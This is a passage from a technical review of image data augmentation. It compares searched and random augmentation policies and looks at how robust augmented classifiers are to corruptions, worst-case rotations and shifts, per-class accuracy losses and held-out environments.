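Ho and colleagues' method trains a population of networks in parallel on a small subset of the data, each with its own augmentation operations, probabilities and magnitudes. At intervals, the program copies the best networks' weights into the worst networks, then changes the worst networks' augmentation settings. *Role-Wise Data Augmentation for Knowledge Distillation* (2020) calls the copying exploitation and the changes exploration. At the end, the program discards the networks and keeps the augmentation schedule for training a new network on the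 full dataset. Because the networks continue from copied weights instead of starting again for each policy, the method needed about a thousandth of AutoAugment's computation.

The learned schedules matched AutoAugment's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and their lowest error on CIFAR-10 was 1.46%. But RandAugment, whose two settings stay fixed during training, also reached an error of 1.5% on CIFAR-10. With Wide-ResNet-28-10, the schedule's accuracy was 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and 83.3% on CIFAR-100, against 97.3% and 83.3% for RandAugment. With a Shake-Shake network on CIFAR-100, the schedule reached 84.7%, less than AutoAugment (85.7%) and TrivialAugment (86.2%). The method made search take far less compute, but these scores provide no evidence that a schedule is better than a constant policy.

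There is no sign that searching beats choosing at random with Adversarial AutoAugment either, which updates its policy after every epoch by rewarding augmentations that lower training accuracy. Müller and Hutter tested TrivialAugment in the same set-up, with eight differently augmented copies of each image in every batch. TrivialAugment scored 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and 84.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.1% and 84.5% for Adversarial AutoAugment.

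A more recent attempt makes a better case. *Ctrl-A*, from March 2026, adjusts the strength of each operation during training with a feedback loop, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. Every five epochs, the program applies each operation at increasing strengths to 1,000 validation images and measures the network's accuracy on them. It then allows strengths up to the point where accuracy falls to a fraction $\xi$ of its normal value. The fraction itself follows the rule

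$$\xi\leftarrow\xi+(1-\xi)(\kappa-2)$$

where $\kappa$ is the loss on augmented training images divided by the loss on unaugmented validation images. A low $\kappa$ is a sign of overfitting. Suppose $\xi=0.9$ and the network classifies 90% of the validation images correctly. The program then permits rotations up to the angle at which accuracy falls to 81%. If $\kappa$ is 1.5, $\xi$ drops to 0.85, and the limit moves to the angle at which accuracy is 76.5%. The network thus gets stronger augmentation as it learns to cope with it.

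The comparisons with TrivialAugment use the same operations and training settings. Ctrl-A applies two operations per image. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | TrivialAugment | Ctrl-A |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.60 ± 0.07 | 97.53 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.03 ± 0.22 | 84.39 ± 0.23 |
| SVHN core, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.13 ± 0.05 | 98.33 ± 0.07 |
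| CIFAR-10, modified training | 97.89 ± 0.18 | 98.20 ± 0.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.74 ± 0.24 | 70.55 ± 0.29 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.36 ± 0.25 | 72.14 ± 0.75 |

The modified training lasts 500 epochs instead of 200 and omits Cutout, among other changes. *Ctrl-A* justifies this setup by showing that the standard recipe's large Cutout square regularises so strongly that it hides differences between methods. With a smaller square, TrivialAugment lost accuracy, while the feedback loop compensated by strengthening the other operations.

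The gains are small but fairly consistent, and they add only about 10% to the training time. It is less clear whether they come from the feedback. Under the modified training, Ctrl-A with one operation per image scored 98.01%, within the uncertainty of TrivialAugment's score, so much of the advantage may come from the second operation. A random policy with two operations would have been the natural control, but that test compared Ctrl-A only with TrivialAugment because the computing budget was limited. RandAugment, tuned on the same operations, scored slightly above TrivialAugment on a much smaller network. The target of 2 and the number of operations were chosen from test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that smaller network, which makes the CIFAR-10 results a little optimistic.

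### Sonar and driving images

The other reply is that the standard list of operations suits everyday photographs, so searching may be worthwhile for unusual data. Moore, Vetaw and Malof (2026), in *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on sonar images of the seabed. Their networks had to pick out 1,660 targets among more than 35,000 pieces of clutter. They tuned the settings of twelve augmentations on SWIN, a transformer network, and then built a policy greedily, adding whichever augmentation helped SWIN most at each step until none helped further.

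The search chose zooming, then ResizeMix (pasting a shrunken image onto another and mixing the labels), small rotations and a change of contrast. On a scale from 0 to 100, SWIN's average precision rose from 74.82 without augmentation to 86.33 with all four. Zooming alone had reached 84.66, so the other three added less than two points.

The policy did not transfer to ResNet-152, a convolutional network:

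| Augmentation for ResNet-152 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 29.57 |
| Best single augmentation (zooming) | 44.55 |
| Policy selected with SWIN | 28.01 |

Zooming was the best single choice for both networks, but the combination that worked best for SWIN did not improve ResNet-152 on one measure and raised its F1 score only from 52.0 to 54.1, far below the 66.0 for zooming alone. Moore and colleagues did not retune the settings for ResNet-152, so the combination might help with better settings. ResNet-152 also did so badly without augmentation that it may have been poorly trained in general.

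In the sonar study, speckle noise and Mixup (blending two images and their labels) helped SWIN but badly hurt ResNet-152, which supports choosing operations carefully for unusual data. This result also adds to the evidence against proxy tasks, although here the architecture changed rather than the size. The study did not include RandAugment or TrivialAugment, so it doesn't show that search beats random choice.

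*Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (Chigot, Oberlin and colleagues, 2026) searched for sequences of up to nine operations that make images from a driving game look like real streets in daylight, at night or in bad weather. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best sequences found so far, and scored each sequence by how well it preserved the scene's structure and how closely it matched the real style. The sequences improved at first but changed little after the fifth of 20 generations, and several from the random first generation were already close to the final best ones. For sequences this short, drawing at random and doing a little selection may be enough.

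### Transformations written by language models

All of these methods choose from a fixed list. A language model can instead write the transformation as a program, which may combine operations and settings that no list includes. *From Brute Force to Semantic Insight* (Shrestha, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) tested this idea with OlympicCoder-7B, an open model for programming problems.

They first generated 6,000 programs by brute force, each with one to three random operations from a standard library. For each program, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for one epoch and recorded its accuracy. They then trained the language model on pairs of programs in which the second had scored higher than the first. The language model wrote ten new programs in each of 28 rounds, and they added the successful ones to its training data. The average accuracy of its programs rose from 43% to 56%, while the best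 brute-force program had reached 61.2%.

Shrestha and colleagues claim that their search needs up to 600 times fewer evaluations than brute force. That figure seems to count only one round of ten programs, and counting all 280 lowers the ratio to about 21. The language model had also learned from the brute-force results, so the total should include those evaluations too. The study doesn't compare the search with RandAugment or TrivialAugment. A single epoch is also a poor test, because strong augmentation slows learning at first and improves results later.

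*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, addressed several of these problems. It compared nine strategies on three datasets. The group still used one epoch to select candidates, but retrained up to ten of the best from each search for 20 epochs. They added a second language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and tried both models with and without the extra training on scored programs. The table shows each strategy's best accuracy after 20 epochs, in per cent.

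| Strategy | Candidates tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 93.5 |
| AutoAugment | 1 | 75.4 | 41.8 | 94.8 |
| RandAugment | 1 | 71.5 | 39.7 | 88.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 80.4 | 48.1 | 94.7 |
| Brute force | 6,000 | 81.2 | 50.3 | 93.9 |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 87.3 | 54.4 | 94.2 |
| OlympicCoder, further trained | 270 | 86.3 | 48.7 | 95.4 |
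| Qwen | 10 | 81.4 | 58.3 | 93.6 |
| Qwen, further trained | 270 | 88.8 | 49.1 | 95.9 |

A language model produced the best program on every dataset, by a wide margin on two of them. This time the factor of 600 is the ratio of 6,000 candidates to ten, and on CIFAR-100 the best program of all was among those ten.

The comparison with random augmentation favors the language models, however. RandAugment and TrivialAugment had one run each at their library defaults, while each language model's score is the best of up to ten retrained candidates. Every result comes from a single random seed. Training was also very short, at twenty epochs. RandAugment and TrivialAugment reach about 97% on CIFAR-10 when a larger network trains for 200 epochs, and nobody has tested whether the generated programs still do better in that setting. Image size could also explain part of the margin, because the brute-force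 programs always resized images to 64 by 64 pixels, whereas in the first study the language model had learned to write programs that enlarged them to 256.

Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also note that they did not retrain a few randomly chosen brute-force programs as a control, so they can't separate the quality of the language models' programs from the harm done by picking the top scorers out of 6,000 noisy results.

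That harm may be large. For ResNet, the rank correlation between a candidate's accuracy after one epoch and after 20 was close to zero on CIFAR-10 (−0.02) and CIFAR-100 (0.02), though it was 0.76 on SVHN. These figures also undermine the first study, which scored every program after one epoch on CIFAR-10. The follow-up's finding about proxy scores is therefore better supported than either paper's claim about language models, which no other group has yet confirmed.

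### Common choices in 2025 and 2026

Shrestha and colleagues write that there is no settled way to choose augmentations for a given task, and that practitioners use anything from fixed random policies to searches that take a lot of compute. According to *Ctrl-A*, people often take operations and strengths from earlier studies or established policies instead of fitting them to their own data. The 2025 audit of clinical models, for example, reused AutoAugment's ImageNet policy. Moore and colleagues hand-tuned individual operations from Torchvision, a widely used image library.

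None of these papers runs a new AutoAugment-style search, and they use RandAugment and TrivialAugment as the standard baselines. None surveys practitioners, so this may not reflect wider practice. Both methods take little compute to try, but they don't always help. In the 20-epoch tests, RandAugment at its library defaults did worse than no augmentation on all three datasets. Müller and Hutter recommend TrivialAugment without reservation only for image classification, because it needed tuning to work for object detection.

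## Do models trained on average over augmentations hold up in the worst case?

Models trained on average over augmentations often fail in the worst case, even when the worst case lies within the range of transformations used in training. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran et al., 2017) trained a network on randomly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images. The network correctly classified 91% of test images under a random rotation and shift. But for 41% of the images, a search found a rotation and shift in the same range that made it fail.

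In other tests, models trained with augmentation keep their lead on new photographs of the same kind, but their lead on distorted photographs depends heavily on how closely the distortions resemble the augmentations.

### New photographs of the same kind

Researchers have reused the CIFAR-10 test set for years, so a method might do well on those 10,000 images but not on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore collected a new test set in 2018, imitating the original procedure. Cubuk and colleagues tested their best AutoAugment network on it and compared the result with two networks that Recht and colleagues had evaluated. The table gives error rates in per cent. For the last two networks, the error on the original set is calculated from the reported increase.

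| Network | Original test set | Re-collected test set | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 2.9 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| PyramidNet without AutoAugment | 3.1 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

The augmented PyramidNet's lead over the one without AutoAugment grew from 1.6 points to 3.3, so the policy's benefit did not depend on the original test images. Cubuk and colleagues emphasise that the error rose by fewer points with AutoAugment, but it rose by a larger factor, nearly tripling with AutoAugment and increasing about two and a half times without it. The two PyramidNets also came from different training runs. Cubuk and colleagues' own PyramidNet had an error of 2.7% on the original set with only flips and crops, so some of the difference probably comes from better training in general.

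This test says little about the worst case, because the new photographs were meant to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Corruptions that resemble the augmentations

Two benchmarks from 2019, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, test classifiers on degraded images. They apply 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary test images, each at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites error rates of 22% on ordinary ImageNet images and 64% on ImageNet-C for the classifiers of the time.

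In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained the same network in several ways and tested it on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10. They removed brightness and contrast from the AutoAugment policy because both appear in the benchmark. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the corruption on which each network had the lowest accuracy when averaged over the five strengths.

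| Training | Ordinary images | Average over corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 96.3 | 77.3 | 54.3 (impulse noise) |
| Added Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 82.9 | 57.0 (contrast) |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 81.0 | 68.8 (impulse noise) |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 86.1 | 70.7 (pixelation) |

AutoAugment had the highest average accuracy and the highest worst-case accuracy, although its search optimized only for accuracy on clean images. On 12 ImageNet-C corruptions, it raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, where it lost about 2.5 points.

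Training with Gaussian noise shows that average accuracy can be misleading. It raised accuracy on shot noise, a related corruption, from 68% to 92%, but lowered accuracy on reduced contrast from 82% to 57%. Average accuracy rose by nearly six points, while worst-case accuracy rose by less than three.

Yin and colleagues explain this trade-off by spatial frequency. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail (high frequencies), so a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark (low frequencies), which fog and contrast changes disturb. The explanation is less helpful for making networks robust to fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, so matching a corruption's frequencies is evidently not enough.

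AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, samples augmentations at random instead of searching for them. For each image, it builds three chains of one to three random operations, blends the three results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original. Blending keeps the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can ruin it. AugMix also adds a loss term that penalises the network when its predictions for the original and two augmented versions differ, so it does more than minimise the average loss over augmented images.

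Hendrycks and colleagues stripped both AugMix and AutoAugment of every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout. Averaged over four networks, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 29.0% with standard training, 26.0% with AutoAugment, 27.2% with adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. On ImageNet-C, they report a network's errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. This was 80.6% with standard training, 72.7% with AutoAugment and 68.4% with AugMix.

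They also separated the parts of the method on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, a Wide-ResNet:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 |
| AutoAugment without overlapping operations | 23.9 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 |
| Random chain and consistency penalty | 14.7 |
| Blended chains, no penalty | 13.1 |
| AugMix (blended chains and penalty) | 11.2 |

Most of the gain came from randomness alone. A fresh random chain for every image beat the searched policy by almost seven points here, a much larger margin than any between searched and random policies on clean CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet-C, the searched policy did better. AutoAugment scored 72.7 and random policies built from the same operations scored 76.1, where lower is better. Corruption tests therefore don't settle whether searching is worthwhile.

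### Measuring the resemblance

Removing a benchmark's operations from the training augmentations may not be enough to make the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on overlaid, transformed copies of images and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training schemes contained. Geometric operations helped a great deal, but colour operations did not help at all. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred, so the geometric operations had in effect trained the network on blur.

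To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe a transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the features that a trained network computes from an image. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\ \bigl\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\bigr\rVert$$

where $A$ is a set of 100,000 random draws from the augmentation scheme and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The distance is small if even one of the draws comes close to the typical corruption.

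They chose a minimum over an average because of an experiment in which they trained networks on images with either impulse noise or motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the average features of training and test transformations grew steadily, but the test error stayed low until almost no training image had impulse noise. A large network can apparently learn to handle a transformation from rare examples. The loss on the rare transformation was not enormous here, though in principle it could have been without affecting the average much.

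This is another reason to doubt that density matching will produce robust models. A policy that closely matches one distribution is unlikely to produce augmentations near many different corruptions, while a broad policy can produce a few near each of several.

Mintun and colleagues then tried all 512 subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6. Adding horizontal shifts to a scheme brought it closer to motion blur, and adding Solarize, which inverts bright pixels, brought it closer to impulse noise. The distance measure failed on some corruptions, including brightness changes.

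An experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this account. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained networks on all the others at the same strength and tested on the one left out. These networks beat AutoAugment on ten of the 13, including pixelation (94% accuracy against 71%), but did worse on fog, contrast and brightness. Many of the corruptions closely resemble others in the benchmark, as shot noise resembles speckle noise and defocus blur resembles Gaussian blur.

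The overlap also affects how robust AutoAugment appears. Mintun and colleagues used the same type of Wide-ResNet and the same training parameters as Hendrycks and colleagues, and the two groups' standard networks had almost the same error on CIFAR-10-C (27.0% and 26.9%). With AutoAugment, the error was 19.4% for Mintun and colleagues but 23.9% for Hendrycks and colleagues. Mintun and colleagues seem to have kept the overlapping operations, which would explain why AutoAugment reduced their error more than twice as much.

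Someone who knows which corruptions to expect can choose augmentations that resemble them. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added wave patterns of single spatial frequencies to AugMix and reduced the error by more than ten points on some severe noise and digital corruptions. They write that the general aim of protecting against one class of corruption without substantial losses on others is still elusive.

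### Corruptions that do not resemble them

Mintun and colleagues also built a benchmark to test augmentations on unfamiliar corruptions. They designed 30 new corruptions and used the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including concentric waves, a checkerboard of hidden squares and scattered sparkles. They adjusted the strengths so that a network trained with default augmentation had about the same error on the new set as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results for other augmentations. The table gives the error in per cent for ResNet-50, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

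| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Worst dissimilar corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 | 84.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 86.5 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 82.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 76.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 74.3 |

DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an altered neural network. All the specialised augmentations did worse on the new corruptions than on the old ones. Patch Gaussian's lead over the default fell from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new corruptions, and AugMix's fell from 8.9 to 5.3. AutoAugment, which had a smaller lead to begin with, reduced the average error but slightly increased the error on the worst corruption, by less than two points. This pattern is a reason for caution about any method judged by its average.

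The choice of corruptions matters even within the new set. Without two of the ten, the error would be practically the same for default augmentation (57.4%) and AutoAugment (57.3%), while AugMix would still be three points better. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as larger training sets or different architectures. They showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, so the new set does not seem to be harder in general.

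Mintun and colleagues found that adding operations dissimilar to a corruption did little harm as long as the scheme also included a similar one. They conclude that a broad scheme may cover many unknown corruptions. They recommend keeping some kinds of corruption hidden while developing a method, just as researchers keep test images hidden.

Later summaries sometimes omit this caution. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation a dominant approach that consistently improves corruption robustness, citing Yin and colleagues among others, but Yin and colleagues write that augmentation rarely helps with every type of corruption.

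### The worst rotation and shift for each image

Corruption benchmarks average over images and strengths, and even the worst corruption in the tables is the same for every image rather than chosen separately for each one. Engstrom and colleagues applied a stricter test. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, trying every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies all 775 versions correctly.

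The table compares this worst-case accuracy with accuracy under one random transformation, both in per cent. "Random augmentation" trains on transformations drawn from the same range as the test. "Worst of ten" draws ten transformations for each training image and trains only on the one with the highest loss.

| Dataset and training | Original images | Random transformation | Worst transformation |
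|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| MNIST, worst of ten | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
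| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem for handwritten digits. It also helped a lot on CIFAR-10, but accuracy was still 32 points lower under the worst transformation than under a random one. On ImageNet, it improved worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on the original images by ten points.

The gap on CIFAR-10 is possible because failures are spread unevenly. The augmented network fails on about 9% of all image-transformation pairs. Those failures belong to about 41% of the images, so those images fail under roughly a fifth of their transformations on average. Different images can fail at different angles, so any single rotation may cause far fewer failures than the worst-case figure. The test takes the maximum loss separately for each image, so the results don't give the largest loss under one transformation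 applied to every image.

Rotations and shifts also reduced accuracy more together than separately. The augmented CIFAR-10 network was 76% accurate under the worst rotation alone, 79% under the worst shift alone and 59% under the worst combination. Widening the training range to 40 degrees and slightly larger shifts raised accuracy under the worst combination only to 62%.

Worst-of-ten training takes about six times as long as ordinary training because it evaluates ten versions of each image before updating the weights on one of them. Compared with random augmentation, it raised worst-case accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on ImageNet. It also raised accuracy under random transformations, slightly on CIFAR-10 and clearly on ImageNet. The two-environment example with $\theta$ had a sharp trade-off between the average and the maximum, but these networks did not have one, perhaps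 because they were flexible enough to fit most of the transformed images. A gap of more than 20 points remained on both datasets.

The measured worst-case accuracy also depends on the search method. Against the CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation, a 200-step gradient search left an apparent accuracy of 86%, while trying ten random transformations reduced it to 80% and the full grid to 59%. The loss has many poor local maxima as the angle and position vary, and the gradient search gets stuck in them. Mądry and colleagues had found much better-behaved maxima for small changes to pixels.

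Worst-case training also doesn't help much if it covers the wrong set of image changes. Networks trained against the worst small pixel changes were 6% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the worst rotation and shift. On MNIST they were 1% accurate, compared with 26% for a standard network.

All these measurements are from 2017, and current networks may well be more accurate. The difference between average and worst-case accuracy still matters, because a network can score well under random transformations even if many individual images have some transformation that makes it fail.

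### Classes that lose accuracy while the mean rises

Averaging accuracy over images can hide a poor result on one class, just as averaging over transformations can hide a poor result on one transformation. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) reports that adding random crops to the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet reduced its accuracy on the class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. With 1,000 equally common classes, a loss of 22 points in one class lowers the mean by only 0.022 points, which a small gain elsewhere can easily offset.

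They found that weight decay, a general penalty on large weights that has nothing to do with image content, causes the same kind of damage. The harm can also carry over to other tasks. Using random crops when training on ImageNet lowered accuracy on one class of a separate wildlife dataset from 70% to 30%.

An operation can be valid for some classes but not others. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a colour change that makes one species of bird look like another. A policy that applies the same operations to every class can't leave out an operation only where it is invalid, and a search based on mean validation accuracy penalises such operations only slightly.

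Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, examined the affected ImageNet classes using annotations that allow several correct labels per image. Most of the classes were ambiguous, often appeared in the same pictures as another class, or differed from another class only in fine details. For such pairs, changing the strength of the augmentation shifts which label the network prefers. For instance, a tight crop of a photograph labelled "desk" might show only the computer on it. Many of the reported accuracy losses therefore disappear when a label for anything in the picture counts as correct.

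The remaining accuracy losses were real confusions between classes. Kirichenko and colleagues improved accuracy on the affected classes by adapting the augmentation to the class. This remedy is simple but requires measuring accuracy by class first. It aims to protect the classes that lose accuracy, unlike Fast AutoAugment's search by class, which barely changed the mean error on CIFAR-100.

### Held-out environments

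Many specialised methods use data from several training environments to prepare a model for a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them on DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image collections, including PACS, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST. Every method gets the same network and tuning effort. Each environment serves in turn as the test environment.

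Ordinary training on the average loss, when carefully tuned, did about as well as the best specialised methods. None of the specialised methods, including one that minimises the largest loss over the training environments, beat it by more than one point on average. For photographs and other natural images, training used random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale.

This is evidence for training on an average, but less clearly for augmentation. The specialised methods used the same augmentations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the augmentations contributed. The main scores are also averages over test environments, and some environments remained very hard. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, ordinary training was about 10% accurate, and the specialised methods were hardly better when they weren't tuned on the test environment.

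Later gains on the benchmark may come more from pre-training than from new methods. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the test images by how well a large pre-trained model already matched them to their labels. Recent methods did very well on the images that the model already matched, but all the methods they tested struggled on the rest. An environment that is new in fine-tuning may therefore resemble data the model was pre-trained on.

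### Generated data and interventions

Image benchmarks rarely specify the interventions that separate their environments, so simulated data from a known causal model allow a more direct test. Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, used such data to ask whether a data generator should respect the causal graph, $\mathcal{G}$.

They compare predictors that may use every variable with "causal" ones that use only the direct causes of the target. They prove that the best causal predictor minimises the worst-case loss over all interventions that leave the target's mechanism unchanged, provided the causes stay within the range seen in training. This extends an earlier result for squared error to other losses.

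The theorem assumes the true distribution, which a generator only approximates. Visentin and Cheridito use a small example to show why a close approximation may not be enough. Let $X$ be $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ with equal probability, and let $Y$ be the sign of $X$. Then $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Suppose a generator always outputs $X=0$ and draws $Y$ as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each point has to move by only $\varepsilon$ to turn one distribution into the other, so the Wasserstein distance between them is almost zero when $\varepsilon$ is small. But the generated $X$ contains no information about $Y$, so the lowest possible mean squared error for predicting $Y$ from $X$ rises from 0 to 1.

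They propose a stricter distance, which only allows matchings of the two distributions that follow the causal graph. They prove that the smallest achievable loss of a causal predictor changes continuously with this distance, given some conditions on the loss. Their generator is a normalising flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns random noise into realistic data. Each function changes one variable and may use only that variable and its direct causes.

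For the experiment, they drew random linear models with Gaussian noise and ten variables, two of which were the targets. They trained several generators on 10,000 samples, had each produce 10,000 synthetic samples, and fitted a causal predictor to those. They then repeatedly changed the mechanism of one randomly chosen variable at a time and recorded the largest error at each strength of intervention.

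With data from two standard generators that ignore the graph, RealNVP and a variational autoencoder, the predictor's error stayed stable as the interventions became stronger, but its worst-case error was clearly higher than with data from the causal flow. Using only direct causes kept the predictor's error from growing, while the quality of the generated data determined how large it was to begin with.

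In a separate comparison on data without a generator, a predictor that used all the variables did better than the causal predictor under weak interventions, because the variables that the target affects also carry information about it. But the worst-case error of the all-variable predictor grew quickly as the interventions got stronger. The causal predictor had a much smaller advantage in median error than in worst-case error, so an evaluation based on typical interventions could easily have missed the difference.

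The experiment favours the causal generator because the program received the correct graph, which nobody has for photographs, and all the relationships were linear. The worst case was the largest error among random interventions, so the true maximum could be higher. The synthetic sample was also no larger than the original one, so the experiment compared how much each generator distorts the data. It did not test whether adding generated samples to real ones would lower the worst-case error.

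## Can the worst case be restored while still sampling?

Suppose an image has 100 equally likely transformed versions, and a model's loss is 0.1 on 99 of them and 5 on the last. The average loss is only 0.149. Ordinary augmentation would draw the high-loss version once in 100 draws on average, and the other updates would use versions the model already handles. A program could instead draw high-loss versions more often, or keep sampling uniformly but give high losses more weight.

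### The worst of several draws

Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, train on the worst of $m$ random copies of each example, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with ten random rotations and shifts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{i\le m}L(x_i',\theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $x_1',\dots,x_m'$ are the random copies of $x$, and $L$ is the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$. The program computes the loss of each copy and updates the network only on the copy with the highest loss. In the example, four draws include the bad version 4% of the time, so the worst of four has an expected loss of 0.29. With 100 draws, the expected loss is 3.2.

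Gong and colleagues analyse the case where the random change is Gaussian noise $z_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel. For small $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{i\le m}L(x+z_i)\Bigr]=L(x)+c_m\,\sigma\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert+O(\sigma^2)$$

where $c_m$ is the expected largest value among $m$ standard normal draws. The middle term penalises a loss that changes steeply with the input. Ordinary averaging has no such term, because to first order the noise raises the loss as often as it lowers it.

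The penalty grows very slowly with the number of draws, since $c_m$ is about 1.0 for four draws and 2.5 for 100. An adversary could raise the loss far more with noise of the same size, because random draws in thousands of dimensions almost never point in the steepest direction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the noise vector has a length of about $55\sigma$. By the same first-order approximation, a vector of that length in the steepest direction would raise the loss by about $55\,\sigma\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert$.

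The method needs $m$ extra forward passes per example, which Gong and colleagues describe as no significant overhead. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so with $m=4$ each update takes a little over twice as much as an ordinary one. They limited the total computation on ImageNet by fine-tuning already trained networks for 5 to 20 epochs. Their augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.9% for ResNet-50, from 79.8% to 80.3% for ResNet-101, and from 85.6% to 85.8% for the largest network. The additional training could account for some of these small gains. The method aims to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and these figures measure that rather than worst-case accuracy.

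The maximum can also apply to units larger than an image. In few-shot learning, where a model learns a new task from a handful of examples, *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (2020) augments each whole task in $m$ ways and trains on the version with the highest loss.

### One transformation for all images

MaxUp chooses a separate copy for every image. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, look for a single sequence of operations that does the most damage when applied to all images. This is closer to the original min-max problem, in which the maximum is over whole environments. For a classifier $g$ and $n$ labelled images, they solve

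$$\min_{T}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{g(T(x_i))=y_i\}$$

The sum counts the classifier's correct answers, so the search looks for the $T$ that makes it smallest. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Each $T$ is a sequence of three or five operations from a list of colour and contrast changes with 211 settings in total. That gives about 9.4 million sequences of three and 400 billion sequences of five.

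The simplest search draws sequences at random and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. Volpi and Murino also use an evolutionary search:

1. Draw ten random sequences and measure the accuracy under each.
2. Choose parents at random, favouring sequences with low accuracy.
3. Join the beginning of one parent to the end of another.
4. Replace each operation with a random one with probability 0.1, measure the accuracy again, and repeat for 99 generations.

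This takes 1,000 evaluations per image, so 1,000 images require a million forward passes, the same number as going through the 50,000 handwritten training digits 20 times.

An ordinary digit classifier's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 16.0% under the worst of 10,000 random sequences. The evolutionary search reduced it to 12.2% with a tenth as many evaluations. The search found sequences worse than 99.9% of random ones after about 310 evaluations.

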